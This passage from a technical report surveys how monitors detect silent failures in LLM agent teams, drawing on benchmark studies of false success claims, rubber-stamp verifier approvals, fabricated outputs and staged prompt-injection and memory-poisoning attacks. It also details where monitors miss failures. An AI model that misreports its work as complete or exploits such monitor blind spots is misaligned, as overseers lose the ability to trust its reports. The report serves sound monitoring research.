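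| The task specification, including the agents' roles | Disobey task specification (11.8%), disobey role specification (1.5%), unaware of termination conditions (12.4%), task derailment (7.4%), premature termination (6.2%) | 39.3% |
| An agent's context, meaning what it had read, received or concluded | Loss of conversation history (2.8%), information withholding (0.85%), ignored other agent's input (1.9%), reasoning–action mismatch (13.2%) | 18.8% |
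| The state of the environment | Incorrect verification (9.1%) | 9.1% |
| The absence of something that should have been said | Fail to ask for clarification (6.8%), no or incomplete verification (8.2%) | 15.0% |

There is no row for wording, because none of the 14 definitions mentions a particular word or phrase. Repetition is the closest to an exception. In one HyperAgent run, the planner wrote the same plan twice, word for word, and a program that compares messages would find that without understanding the text. Such a program is a structural monitor, though, rather than a list of keywords.

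To detect the failure modes in the second row, a monitor needs access to the task. A team of AG2 agents was asked for the size of a concert audience according to Courtney. Courtney had put it at 48, and Kelly thought the true figure was 40. The agents answered 8, the difference between the two figures, which would have been the right answer to a slightly different question.

In an agent team, one agent may also hold the task specification while another does the work. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) enforced this in *TeamBench* with separate sandboxes. A planner read the full requirements, an executor edited the files working only from a brief, and a verifier approved or rejected the result. Across 792 runs on 15 tasks, the planner's side of the log contained an average of 79% of the words and values critical to the specification, while the executor's tool inputs and outputs contained 24%.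 The 24% is a lower bound on what reached the executor, because the executor could follow a requirement without repeating its wording. Even so, a monitor attached only to the executor would often have no requirement to check the work against.

Another agent's approval does not reliably show that the work is correct. When the verifiers in Kim and colleagues' experiments gave a verdict, they approved 49.4% of the submissions that a deterministic grader rejected. Some verifiers merely repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. A text pattern that treats "approved" as a sign of success would miss all of these wrongly approved submissions.

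Omissions are also hard to catch, because they leave no text to match. In one AG2 problem, Scarlett bought 20 fish at an unstated price. The agents used 20 as the cost in dollars and answered that she had spent $43. To catch this, a monitor would have to detect that nobody had stated a price or asked for one.

Language models have struggled to identify omissions even when given the complete text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, then gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version and asked which lines were missing. The best model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.2%, and no model scored above 40% on the code changes. When the researchers inserted foreign lines instead, the three models they tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86% on code.

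The texts were not agent traces, and all of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the numbers may well be out of date. The comparison with insertions is still informative, as is a further test in which Fu and colleagues marked each gap with a placeholder and scores rose by 35.7% on average. A handoff form with required fields might help in a similar way, because even a simple pattern can find an empty "price per fish" field, but someone has to know in advance that the price matters.

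### Doubtful placements

Premature termination could move to the first row. A run that stops after three messages when similar runs take thirty has an unusual shape, which a monitor can measure. The share of labels that a monitor could recognise from shape would then rise from 17.9% to 24.1%. But a short run may have had an easy task. Cemri and colleagues' example of premature termination is the HyperAgent edit that was reported but never made. That failure has nothing to do with length, and a monitor would have to open the file to detect it.

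Unawareness of termination conditions is a similar case. In the example from AG2, the assistant explained that a problem about gift bows lacked the information needed to solve it. The other agent replied with a fixed instruction to continue, and the same exchange repeated. A repetition counter would catch this loop, but it would miss a team that finishes its task and then spends five varied, sensible-looking turns polishing the result, because catching that requires knowing when the task was done. Counting this mode as recognisable from shape brings the total to 36.5%.

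Even 17.9% is generous in one respect, because MAST defines step repetition as *unnecessary* repetition, and whether a step was necessary depends on the task. Sebin and colleagues' IT-automation agent, for instance, often repeated steps in runs that succeeded. A counter can reliably find repeated steps, but it cannot distinguish the failures from the necessary repetitions.

Whether reasoning–action mismatch shows in the text depends heavily on what the log includes, so it is hard to classify. In a HyperAgent run on pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the navigating agent worked out a fix in its reasoning, but its message to the planner gave only the location of the code. A monitor with both texts could compare them, but one with only the messages between agents would have just a helpful and accurate reply to check.

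Incorrect verification could arguably go under the task specification, since a tester that approves a broken chess program has failed to apply the rules of chess. The row for the state of the environment would then be empty. That would reflect MAST's categories more than how agent teams fail, because MAST has no mode for false success, the failure that most plainly requires checking the environment.

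An earlier mapping by Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2026) is roughly the same. Their monitoring system for agent teams, *LumiMAS*, has one detector for execution measurements, such as run time and token counts, and another for the meaning of the agents' messages. They match the execution measurements with step repetition, conversation reset and premature termination, the three modes that make up the 24.1% above. They say that detecting failure to ask for clarification and the two verification modes typically requires explicit reasoning about whether the task is complete or the output valid. They do not assign unawareness of termination conditions to either detector. This is only mild support, because Solomon and colleagues are explaining a design and both mappings start from the same definitions.

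Depending on which of these counts is used, between 64% and 82% of the labels cannot be assigned from repetition and run length alone. A different mix of systems would change the exact figure, but only a very different mix would make those two signals sufficient.

### Paraphrases, other languages and harmless errors

Text patterns also have trouble classifying what agents say. Anthropic describes string matching as brittle because valid answers that differ from the expected form do not match. The hand-written patterns in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) illustrate this problem. Advani studied single agents, not teams, on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. A program had already identified the 1,730 failed runs from the final database state, so the patterns only had to sort them by whether the agent claimed success or admitted that it had not finished.

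One set of patterns matched claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" or "you're all set". The other matched admissions of failure and handovers, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". The patterns classified 616 runs as false successes and 753 as honest failures. In the remaining 361, or 20.9%, either both sets matched or neither did. A human reader agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200 classified runs. Patterns can detect what an agent *claimed* fairly well because that depends largely on its words.

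It is easy to write sentences that the patterns misclassify. "The money is on its way back to your card" is a claim that a refund is under way, but it matches nothing in either set. "No refund has been issued" is honest, but it matches the completion set because it contains "has been". The German sentence "Ihre Rückerstattung wurde veranlasst" ("your refund has been initiated") doesn't match either set because the patterns are in English. A developer can fix each case once someone notices it, but agents can rephrase a claim in more ways than anyone will list.

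The completion patterns would be much worse at finding failures among all runs, because agents that really have changed a booking also tend to announce it. The same collection contains 8,146 successful runs. If all of them ended with a matching claim, the 616 false successes would make up only 7% of the alarms.

Searching for words such as "error" can cause false alarms, particularly in teams that write or repair software. The task in the pylint run was to replace a long error report with a friendlier message, so "error", "exception" and "traceback" appear throughout the agents' discussion. A keyword monitor would raise an alarm whether or not the team succeeded. The run did contain a fault, since the fix never reached the planner, but the alarm would have been correct only by coincidence.

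In another HyperAgent run, the agent that executes code found that the lightgbm library was missing and rewrote the test to use a different one. It then got an error about a broken installation, reinstalled the package and carried on. These steps were ordinary debugging. The fault came at the end, when the agent failed to account for its own substitution and reported to the planner that lightgbm still had to be installed. An engineer following the keyword alarms would have started with the problems the agent had already solved.

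### Wording that predicts failure without defining it

Text may still help detect semantic failures. Even when the failure is a missing refund, certain words can tend to appear in the runs where it happens, and a classifier trained on labelled runs can learn which ones.

Suppose that 1,000 runs end with "Your refund has been processed" and that in 70 of them no refund exists. The sentence is identical in every run, so it can't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Suppose also that agents usually quote the invoice number when they have looked up the invoice, and that the number is missing from 100 runs, 50 of which are false claims. A monitor that flags these 100 runs has a recall of 71% and a precision of 50%. It misclassifies 70 runs (50 false alarms and 20 misses), so its accuracy is the same as that of a monitor that never raises an alarm. But a reviewer who opens the 100 flagged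 runs finds 50 missing refunds, compared with about seven in 100 runs chosen at random.

The best score any monitor can give a text is the share of runs with that text that fail. The information argument shows only that this share is not always 0 or 1. A monitor therefore can't always tell from the text whether a run failed, but it can still be very useful if, for example, the share is 2% for some texts and 50% for others.

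Whether a refund has failed depends on the state of the billing system, and a missing invoice number in the agent's message is only correlated with that failure. If a developer tells the agent to quote the invoice number in every message, the monitor will stop raising alarms even though refunds are still missing, while a check of the billing system would still catch them.

Before LLM agents were common, research on fake news had found that style gives only limited evidence of falsehood. People tend to write differently when they lie, so researchers hoped to recognise machine-written misinformation by its style. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) had a language model add short answers to news articles, labelled the answers true or false, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It was right 71% of the time,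 against about 50% for guessing. When they instead falsified articles by changing two negations, accuracy fell to 53%. Style was a fairly reliable sign that a machine had written a sentence, but the model wrote true and false sentences in much the same way. Still, 71% is well above chance, so the wording of true and false answers did differ somewhat.

Advani found a much stronger correlation in agent runs. A classifier trained on word frequencies separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not been trained on. Some of that may be circular, because the false successes were labelled using patterns that also relied on wording. "Has been" and "successfully" were among the most informative terms, but it took about 140 terms to account for half of the classifier's total feature importance, more than anyone would list by hand.

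The correlation also weakened when Advani tested the classifier on runs unlike those it was trained on, as one would expect if the correlation did not define the failure. AUROC fell to about 0.69 when the classifier was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. It was 0.73 when the training runs came from an older version of the benchmark with 2024 models.

Some signals are more closely tied than others to what makes a run a false success. Advani also studied coding agents on AppWorld, where the classifier used the sequence of calls instead of words. The strongest sign of a false success was repeated reading of data, such as payment histories or liked songs, followed by a report of completion. If the task was to send a payment, a run with no call that changes anything must have failed, whatever the domain or model. The same sequence would be correct if the user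 had only asked how much they had spent, so the monitor again needs access to the task.

In a small experiment, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of 50 honest failures as confident reports of success, leaving the tool calls and outcomes unchanged. The classifier then scored 10 of the 50 as false successes. A failed run that ends with a claim of success is a false success, so the other 40 look more like the mistakes, although Advani treats the 10 as cases in which the rewriting fooled the classifier.

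## How often failures are silent, in test suites and in production

A monitor for silent failures is worth running only if a good share of failures are silent. The most direct count comes from Ma and colleagues, whose MAESTRO suite records what agent teams do as they run. They found that 75.17% of the recorded failures were silent and 24.84% were explicit. Other counts differ widely from this one, depending on the model, the framework and what the researchers were able to check.

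### Three question-answering teams

MAESTRO contains twelve teams, but the failure count probably covers only three of them. According to the paper's outline, the failure analysis uses a smaller suite of three question-answering systems, although the caption above the results refers to "all experiments". The three systems are CRAG, which specialises in looking up documents; Plan-and-Execute, which splits a question into steps and revises the plan as it goes; and LATS, which searches a tree of possible solutions.

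Ma and colleagues ran each system at least 20 times, used six Gemini and GPT models, and stopped any run that reached ten minutes. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the answers were correct and what had gone wrong, using signals from the run such as stalls and unfinished output. The last column below shows classes inferred from the published totals.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Class |
|---|---|---|
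| Missing or underspecified output | 47.61% | Silent |
| Wrong fact or entity | 27.66% | Silent |
| Empty answer | 15.96% | Explicit |
| Exception | 6.38% | Explicit |
| Timeout | 1.86% | Explicit |
| Other | 0.54% | Explicit |

Counting empty answers as silent raises the silent share of failures substantially, to 91%. Only the exceptions and timeouts, 8.24% of failures, are explicit under any reasonable definition.

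The percentages are consistent with 283 silent failures out of 376. With that many cases, chance alone would move the silent share by about four points either way. The choice of teams, questions and models probably affects it much more.

Nearly two thirds of the silent failures were missing or underspecified outputs, which a person reading them might notice at once. One agent team replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly. One judge model labelled this an empty answer and another labelled it a wrong fact, so the same reply could count as explicit or silent depending on the judge.

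The models also tended to fail differently. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite often returned an empty answer when it was uncertain, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite usually gave too little detail, and GPT-4o-mini tended to give complete answers with wrong facts. A developer who replaced GPT-4o-mini with Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite might therefore see many silent failures become explicit, even if the team failed just as often. All six models were more than a year old by October 2026, so a team using current models could have a different share of silent failures.

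The researchers' ten-minute time limit also affected the split. In some Plan-and-Execute runs, one agent found the correct answer, but the planning agent kept rejecting it until the run timed out. The wrong rejection was a semantic fault, and it became explicit only because of the time limit.

These figures are shares of failures, not of runs. CRAG answered 70.6% of questions correctly on average and Plan-and-Execute 48.3%. If three quarters of each system's failures were silent, about 22% of CRAG's runs and 39% of Plan-and-Execute's failed without an error signal.

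### Models that break the required format

In one *MASLab* experiment, most failures were explicit. The AgentVerse framework first asks a model which agents to recruit, and the model has to reply with a set number of agents in a fixed format. With Qwen-2.5-14B, format errors made up 52.89% of the failures on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and 57.44% on the mathematics test MATH. The remaining failures were wrong answers.

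On a third test, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the published shares are 22.34% format errors and 79.66% wrong answers. These add up to 102%, probably because of a typo, since 77.66% would make the total exactly 100%. Wrong answers are a clear majority with either number. With the same model and framework, the share of explicit failures therefore ranged from less than a quarter to more than half, depending on the questions.

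The researchers picked this case because AgentVerse had done unusually badly with the 14-billion-parameter model. With the 72-billion-parameter model from the same family, AgentVerse scored 72.0% on MMLU-Pro, slightly above the 69.8% the model scored alone, so format errors can't have been nearly as common with the larger model.

Larger models can still often fail in ways other than giving a wrong answer. With GPT-4.1, a team of agents called OWL-Roleplaying failed 66% of the tasks on GAIA, a test for assistants with tools. Errors in tool use caused 45.0% of those failures, and wrong final answers caused 36.7%. It is unclear how many of the tool errors were explicit, since a tool can return a plausible wrong value, as in Kraishan's experiments.

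The grading method can distort the count as well. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, AgentVerse scored 79.0% on MATH when a language model compared its answers with the correct ones, but 25.6% under a rule that compared the text. The language-model graders agreed with human readers more than 98% of the time, while the best text rule agreed with them 65% of the time. The text rule would have counted many correct answers as silent failures.

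Kim and colleagues had similar trouble with small open models in TeamBench, their benchmark with separate sandboxes for planner, executor and verifier. Models from the Qwen 3 family never solved more than 5.6% of the tasks, alone or in a team, and gpt-oss-20b fell from 17.8% alone to 2.2% in a full team. Nearly all of these failures occurred because the models wrote malformed tool calls, used up their output limit on reasoning before they called a tool, or didn't write the file that certifies the result.

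A simple program can detect all three faults, but they are explicit only if the program also reports them. TeamBench's software, for example, logged a malformed tool call as a turn in which nothing happened. The missing file could also be a false alarm. Several frontier models working alone didn't write it even though their work passed every other check, and Kim and colleagues counted those runs as successes.

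The results for stronger models were less clear, because the silent share depends on whether runs without a valid verdict count as failures. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini to the three roles in every possible combination, in 2,025 runs overall. In 942 of them the verifier left no valid verdict, for instance because the run timed out. The 49.4% rate of wrong approvals mentioned earlier excludes these runs. If they also count as failures, the rate drops to 22.3%.

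### Patches that pass the tests and are still insecure

A run can pass all its tests and still contain a failure that the tests don't check for. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, looked for such failures in programming tasks with a security risk. They gave 150 Python tasks to four agent teams and three single agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, and obtained 1,030 usable traces.

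A patch that did not parse or that failed a functional test counted as an explicit failure. A security scanner checked the remaining patches for known vulnerabilities, and a scoring program checked them for risky combinations, such as user input in code that runs shell commands. One researcher then read every flagged patch, and a second independently reviewed a subset. They confirmed 170 silent failures, or 16.5% of all runs.

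In one task, the agent had to repair code that built a shell command from user input, which would let an attacker run their own commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the patch passed. The agent left out a necessary protection in 48.2% of the confirmed failures, introduced a new vulnerability in 30.6%, and added a defence that was too weak in 21.2%.

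With tests alone, all 170 runs would have counted as successes. The 16.5% is a share of all runs and covers only security, so it is not comparable with MAESTRO's 75%, which is a share of failures. It is also a minimum, because nobody read the patches that neither program had flagged. Bai and colleagues report that the teams' own reviewing agents did not stop the confirmed failures. We can't judge how good these reviewers were from that, because any fault that a reviewer caught and had repaired would not appear among the 170 runs.

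### Eight weeks of one assistant in production

Wu's case study of a personal assistant can't show what share of failures are silent, because Wu included only incidents in which the system had failed while every automated indicator showed normal operation. The study does show how such failures arise, how long they last and who notices them. The assistant sends digests and answers to its owner through chat apps. It isn't a team of agents with assigned roles, though some of its scheduled jobs pass their results to other jobs.

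Between 9 April and 2 June 2026, 22 incidents met the criteria and received a full postmortem. Some involved more than one fault, and Wu counted at least 28 times when an error signal existed but never reached a human in a usable form. Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | What happens | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Environment quirk | Correct code behaves differently on the production computer | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text-processing tool stopped at a malformed character, which disabled the monitoring script for seven days |
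| B. Wrong assumption | The code expects a file layout or output format that production does not follow | 4 | A program read a model's output by line number, so one missing line shifted every later field |
| C. Swallowed or diluted error | One layer discards the error or strips out its cause | 5 | An alert gave only "502: Bad Gateway" for two days, when the cause was a used-up quota |
| D. Fabrication | The system turns bad context into a confident false output | 4 | An invented industry crisis |
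| E. Omitted step or blind instrument | Somebody skips a deployment step, or a diagnostic tool fails and its empty output looks normal | 8 | A backup failed for 60 days |

The example for class C is an explicit failure under this report's definition, since the owner received an error message. Wu includes it because the message was useless, and estimates that other readers might classify two or three incidents differently.

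The invented "Hugging Face platform crisis" belongs to class D, and it started as an explicit error. A nightly job used a language model to extract findings from about 290 notes, then asked a model to look for connections among them. A malformed character in a note crashed the program while it was writing a request, so it sent only part of the request, which the receiving program rejected with an HTTP 400 error. But the job's logging function printed the error message to the same channel as the results, so the job saved strings such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as findings. The second model call based its analysis on these strings.

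The most important repair was a single operator that sent log messages to a separate channel. A text-pattern monitor could also have caught the failure by searching the stored findings for "HTTP Error" before the second call. That call turned the error into an ordinary-looking article, so a search of the finished digest might well have found nothing.

In another incident, a system alert ended up in the chat history. When the owner asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model gave invented instructions for changing the computer's security settings. A script, rather than a language model, produced one of the four fabrications. After a model call failed, the script filled a weekly review with leftover headings and recorded that a model had written it.

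### Who noticed

A person reading the assistant's output found about 70% of the silent failures, or roughly 15 of the 22 if the share refers to incidents. The figure is approximate because Wu describes the shares as qualitative. Typically, the reader noticed that a digest seemed shallow or that yesterday's analysis had not arrived, which required knowing what the system was supposed to deliver.

By the end of the study, the assistant had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which are automated rules about its code and configuration. Its tests and checks kept passing during most of the incidents. This understates how well the tests work, because failures they caught in time never became silent incidents.

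A retrospective audit of 15 incidents is more informative. The governance checks in place beforehand could not have fully caught any of them and would have given partial warning of two. With the checks added afterwards, at least half of the protection needed to prevent a repeat was in place for 13 of the 15. Sixty-seven of the checks also failed silently, because they had been running empty code for months and so always passed. Wu discovered this only after deliberately introducing a fault that a new check should have caught.

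Human readers do not always check output closely. The assistant's owner sets aside half an hour a week to look at its output as an ordinary user would. In a small study by Kim and colleagues, people who worked with two agents spent a median of three minutes on a task and approved the result in 16 of 17 sessions, although the submissions passed an average of 79% of the grader's checks.

The case study also has no independent annotators. Wu and Claude, the Anthropic model that served as coding assistant, developed and ran the system, classified the incidents and wrote the paper together. The examples are detailed enough to show that these mechanisms exist, but the number of incidents per class may not generalize to other systems.

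### Estimating the failures that nobody found

An explicit failure shows up in the log by itself. A silent one enters the count only if somebody has another way to find it, such as the correct answers in MAESTRO, the security scanner in Bai and colleagues' experiments or the owner's weekly reading. If *E* is the number of explicit failures, *S* the number of silent ones and *r* the share of silent failures that the researchers find, then

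observed silent share = *rS* / (*E* + *rS*)

If a system has 100 explicit and 300 silent failures, 75% of its failures are silent, but researchers who find only a third of the silent ones will report 50%. Wu's data also leave out undetected failures, since a failure that was still silent when the study ended could not be recorded. The longest silence was therefore at least 60 days, and perhaps much longer.

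In Kraishan's experiments, agents noticed explicit errors much more often than plausible wrong values. If agents then repair some of the errors they notice, the faults left to count at the end of a run will be disproportionately silent. Kraishan planted the faults and so could measure how many silent ones the agents noticed, but not how often such faults arise on their own.

To estimate what share of their own service's failures are silent, developers would have to check a random sample of the runs that appeared to succeed. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 runs end in an explicit error, and that a careful review of 200 of the other 9,900 finds five wrong results. That suggests about 250 silent failures, or 71% of all failures. Because the review found only five cases, the 95% confidence interval for that share is wide, from about 45% to 85%.

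## Tests of monitors built on patterns, counts and run structure

### A rule for reported errors

The simplest useful monitor checks whether any part of a run reported an error. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, spell out such a rule for agent teams. They store each run as a series of events, such as an agent's action, a tool call or a tool's result. For each event *v*, the rule computes

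S(*v*) = max{S_node(*v*), S_tool(*v*), S_status(*v*)}

Each term on the right is either 1 or 0:

- S_node is 1 if the event's own error field contains anything.
- S_tool is 1 if the error field of the tool's result contains anything.
- S_status is 1 if the tool's status is "failed", "failure", "error", "timeout" or "timed_out".

The rule raises an alarm if any term is 1. Because it reads only these fields, it would not fire when agents merely discuss an error message, as they did in the pylint run. Software fills in these fields only when something reports an error, so the rule can find explicit failures but not silent ones. It also fires on errors that the team has already dealt with.

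Luan and colleagues ran teams built with AG2, CrewAI and Magentic-One on 200 web tasks, all with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Of the 600 runs, 536 failed. Three annotators labelled each failure independently, and a fourth settled the final labels. The paper gives no count of the failures that the error rule would catch, but one label, "unresolved runtime condition", is close to what the rule detects. It applies when a team ran into an error, or could not get the evidence it needed, and carried on without resolving the problem. The annotators gave this label to 289 failures, leaving 247 (46%) without it.

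The 46% is only a rough estimate of the share the rule would miss. The rule would also miss some of the 289, because a page can load normally and still lack the data the team needs. It would flag some of the 247 if an unrelated error occurred elsewhere in the run.

In one of the labelled runs, an AG2 team had to work out the refund for orders cancelled in February 2023. It tried twice to open the shop's website with a placeholder instead of a web address, and got an error both times. The team then answered 58.99, but the correct amount was 406.53. The error rule would catch this run, even though the final answer looks ordinary.

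It would miss two other runs. In the first, the task was to find a route from Stephen King's home town to the nearest national park. The team opened King's Wikipedia page, asked for coordinates, received none and opened the same page again. All three requests had the status "success". In the second, a CrewAI team had to list the products and prices in a shop's latest completed order. It answered "Product B" for 9.99 and "Product A" for 19.99, then added that it would have to open the shop's admin page to get the actual data. It had not called any tools, so there was no status to check.

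Luan and colleagues also wrote broader rules that would catch both of these runs. One flags a repeated request, and another flags an answer to a task that needs tools if no tool has returned a successful result. A language model reviewed the alarms and could reject them but not add new ones. Together, the rules and the model flagged a step in all 536 failed runs. The test included no successful runs, so a monitor that flagged every run would have scored just as well.

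The repairs are better evidence that the alarms were informative. When the researchers restarted each failed run from the flagged step with an instruction based on the alarm, 20.15% of the runs succeeded, compared with 3.73% when they restarted from a random step with a generic instruction. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of restarting at the flagged step from the effect of the more specific instruction.

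### Rules for sequences of actions

A rule can also match several actions in a row. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Cadence*, tested LivePlan, a monitor that compares a coding agent's actions with predefined patterns. When a pattern matches, a language model writes advice for the agent. A single agent worked on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bugs from real software projects. It failed on 152 of them, and LivePlan never fired in 35 of those runs (23%).

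Two experts read the 35 runs and found three kinds of fault: the agent had changed the wrong part of the code, changed the right part with faulty logic, or fixed only some of the bug. An agent can make any of these mistakes and still open a file, edit it, run the tests and submit the patch in the same order as one that fixes the bug, so a monitor would have to understand the bug to tell the two apart.

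In the other 117 failed runs (77%), a LivePlan rule fired at least once, but this does not show that LivePlan detected the failures. A rule may have fired on a harmless repeated command while the real fault went unnoticed. The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because the counts do not cover how often the rules fired on the 148 bugs that the agent fixed.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because any run that LivePlan saved by catching a fault and giving advice counts as a success and is left out of the 152. This probably didn't happen often. Without a monitor, the same agent failed on 155 of the 300 bugs, so if both tests used the same model, the advice saved a net total of only three runs. Wang and colleagues also had an interest in finding LivePlan's weaknesses, since they propose a competing monitor.

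### Learning what a normal run looks like

A developer who can't list failure patterns in advance can train a monitor on normal runs and have it flag runs that look different. LumiMAS, from Solomon and colleagues, does this for agent teams. Its execution detector, a structural monitor, reduces each agent's work to a few numbers, such as the time taken, the tokens used and the number of tool calls. These go into an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder is trained only on normal runs of the application, more than 2,000 of them, so it tends to reconstruct unusual runs badly. The size of the reconstruction error is the alarm score.

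The semantic detector applies the same method to numerical representations of what the agents wrote, and a third detector combines the two.

Solomon and colleagues tested all three on five kinds of failure. They built one team around questions that tend to provoke invented answers and another around questions about stereotypes. The other three were staged attacks. In direct prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in the user's input. In indirect prompt injection, the agents read a malicious web page that sends them from link to link. In memory poisoning, the attacker plants false information in the team's database. Each test set held 100 normal runs and 100 failed ones. The table gives recall, then the false-alarm rate, for teams running on GPT-4o mini.

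| Failure | Execution detector | Semantic detector | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented answers | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% |
| Bias | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% |
| Direct prompt injection (average of three attacks) | 83% / 40% | 87% / 23% | 84% / 24% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% |
| Memory poisoning | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% |

The execution detector did best against the malicious web page, because agents that follow links in circles produce long, busy runs. Memory poisoning has little effect on the shape of a run, since agents look up a false fact the same way as a true one. In that test, the execution detector flagged three quarters of the normal runs, and its accuracy was 52%, close to chance. Adding the semantic detector did not solve the problem. The GPT-4o judge that Solomon and colleagues ran for comparison caught 93%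 of the biased runs with 11% false alarms, but it flagged 87% of the normal runs in the web-page test, where the execution detector had done best.

On average, the combined detector had a recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 27%. In a service where 1% of runs fail, those rates would give a precision of about 3%. LumiMAS can have a language model check its alarms, which cut the false-alarm rate by about 60%. Even if the check never rejected a real failure, in that service more than 90% of the remaining alarms would be false.

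Solomon and colleagues chose the thresholds using a second set of 200 labelled runs, half of them failures. Developers who don't yet know how their agents will fail would not have such a set to help them choose thresholds.

Besides the three MAST modes matched to the execution detector, Solomon and colleagues assign five to the semantic detector: both kinds of disobedience, loss of conversation history, task derailment and reasoning–action mismatch. Together, the modes LumiMAS is meant to cover account for 60.8% of the labels in Cemri and colleagues' dataset. It leaves out failure to ask for clarification and the two verification modes, which account for another 24.1%, although a skipped check might show up indirectly as an unusually short run. LumiMAS would therefore probably not flag the ChatDev team that approved a broken chess program.

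Solomon and colleagues did not measure recall for each failure mode. Most of the failures in their tests came from attacks, while those in MAST came from agent teams that failed without being attacked.

### Watching a run step by step

LumiMAS evaluates a run from its complete log. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tests, mainly on single agents, a monitor that can raise an alarm during the run. After each step, the basic version of the monitor records 43 numbers summarising the text, the model's uncertainty about its own words, and details of the action, such as its latency and whether it returned an error. A small network trained on healthy runs predicts the next step's numbers, and the monitor measures how far off the prediction was.

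One surprising step may be noise, so the monitor keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − κ)

Here z_t is the surprise at step *t*, measured in standard deviations from what is usual in healthy runs, and κ is a fixed allowance that the monitor subtracts at each step. If κ is 0.5 and every step after a fault has a surprise of 1.5, the total rises by 1 per step and reaches 8 after eight steps, although no single step stands out. In a healthy run the surprise averages about zero, so the total keeps falling back. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Dubey calibrates on healthy runs so that about 5% of them would trigger an alarm.

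The monitor caught 71% of failures at a false-alarm rate of 4.4% in a simulation where a program generated the 43 numbers directly and no language model ran. Dubey treats the simulation as a study of how the detector works and bases no claims about real agents on it.

Detection rates vary much more on runs of real models. Dubey injected faults into these runs and scored the monitor on nine datasets, not all of which contain every fault.

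| Injected fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors that pile up | 17% to 100%, and at least 55% in seven of nine datasets |
| Change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
| Garbled tool result | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0% to 20% |

As with LumiMAS, detection was good when the fault changed what the agent did and poor when it changed only the content. Dubey then added measurements of the content itself, such as how closely a search result resembles the query, which raised overall detection of corrupted content from 28% to 59%. A wrong number in the right format remained undetectable, so the monitor would presumably miss a 40% discount in place of a 10% one.

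The monitor also sometimes exceeded its 5% budget for false alarms. In one comparison on real runs, it caught 54% of failures but flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs (17%). Checks written in ordinary code did better on the same runs. Recomputing the agent's stated total from the tool results it had received caught 60% of the failures with no false alarms. Adding a check that the agent had made every required call raised the share of failures caught to 96%.

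Faults that arose on their own were harder for the monitors to detect than injected ones. Of 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. In seven of them the agent stopped without an answer, in three it made up a count, and in one it blended in material that it had not retrieved. The monitors caught one of the three invented counts, and they ranked the failures as a group no higher than the successes. A five-line program caught all seven runs that stopped without an answer, with no false alarms, by checking whether the last step was empty or a bare tool call. The sample is tiny, but the results suggest starting with the five-line program.

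Dubey also ran the monitor on AFTraj-2K, a set of runs released with a project on auditing multi-agent systems. The AUROC was 0.745, but at the 5% budget the monitor caught only 4.8% of the failures, about what flagging one run in twenty at random would achieve. AUROC averages over all thresholds, and this monitor ranked runs reasonably well overall but not at the strict thresholds a service would use. One cause is that in 61% of the failures, the run ended within three steps of the first mistake, so the running total had little chance to build up. Among the few failures with at least nine steps left, the monitor caught about half.

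ATBench is another outside benchmark, which labels runs as safe or unsafe. On it, the monitor caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have and 4% of the runs with inaccurate information.

A monitor of this kind also has to learn what is normal for each system separately. When Dubey trained it on runs of a Qwen model and applied it to a Llama model doing the same tasks, it flagged 75% of healthy runs and its AUROC fell to 0.53. Retraining it on the Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. LumiMAS has a milder version of this problem. Replacing a team's tools can require retraining, but rewording a task usually doesn't.

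### How much run length explains

Failed runs often differ from successful ones in length, and a complicated monitor may detect little more than that difference. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, using single agents that handle airline and retail customers in tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark Advani used. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced 660 runs, of which only 64 succeeded. Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent stopped too early and often handed the customer to a human.

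They compared very simple signals with two more elaborate kinds of structural monitor, which they rebuilt from published descriptions.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Phrases that suggest giving up (165 other runs) | 0.59 |
| Repeated tool calls and repeated text | 0.67 |
| Sequences of tools that are rare in successful runs | 0.62 |

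Counting the steps did at least as well as either rebuilt monitor, though the margins of error overlap. The repetition monitor had little to detect because an agent that gives up early doesn't repeat its actions. It found identical calls or repeated tool sequences in only 27% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones.

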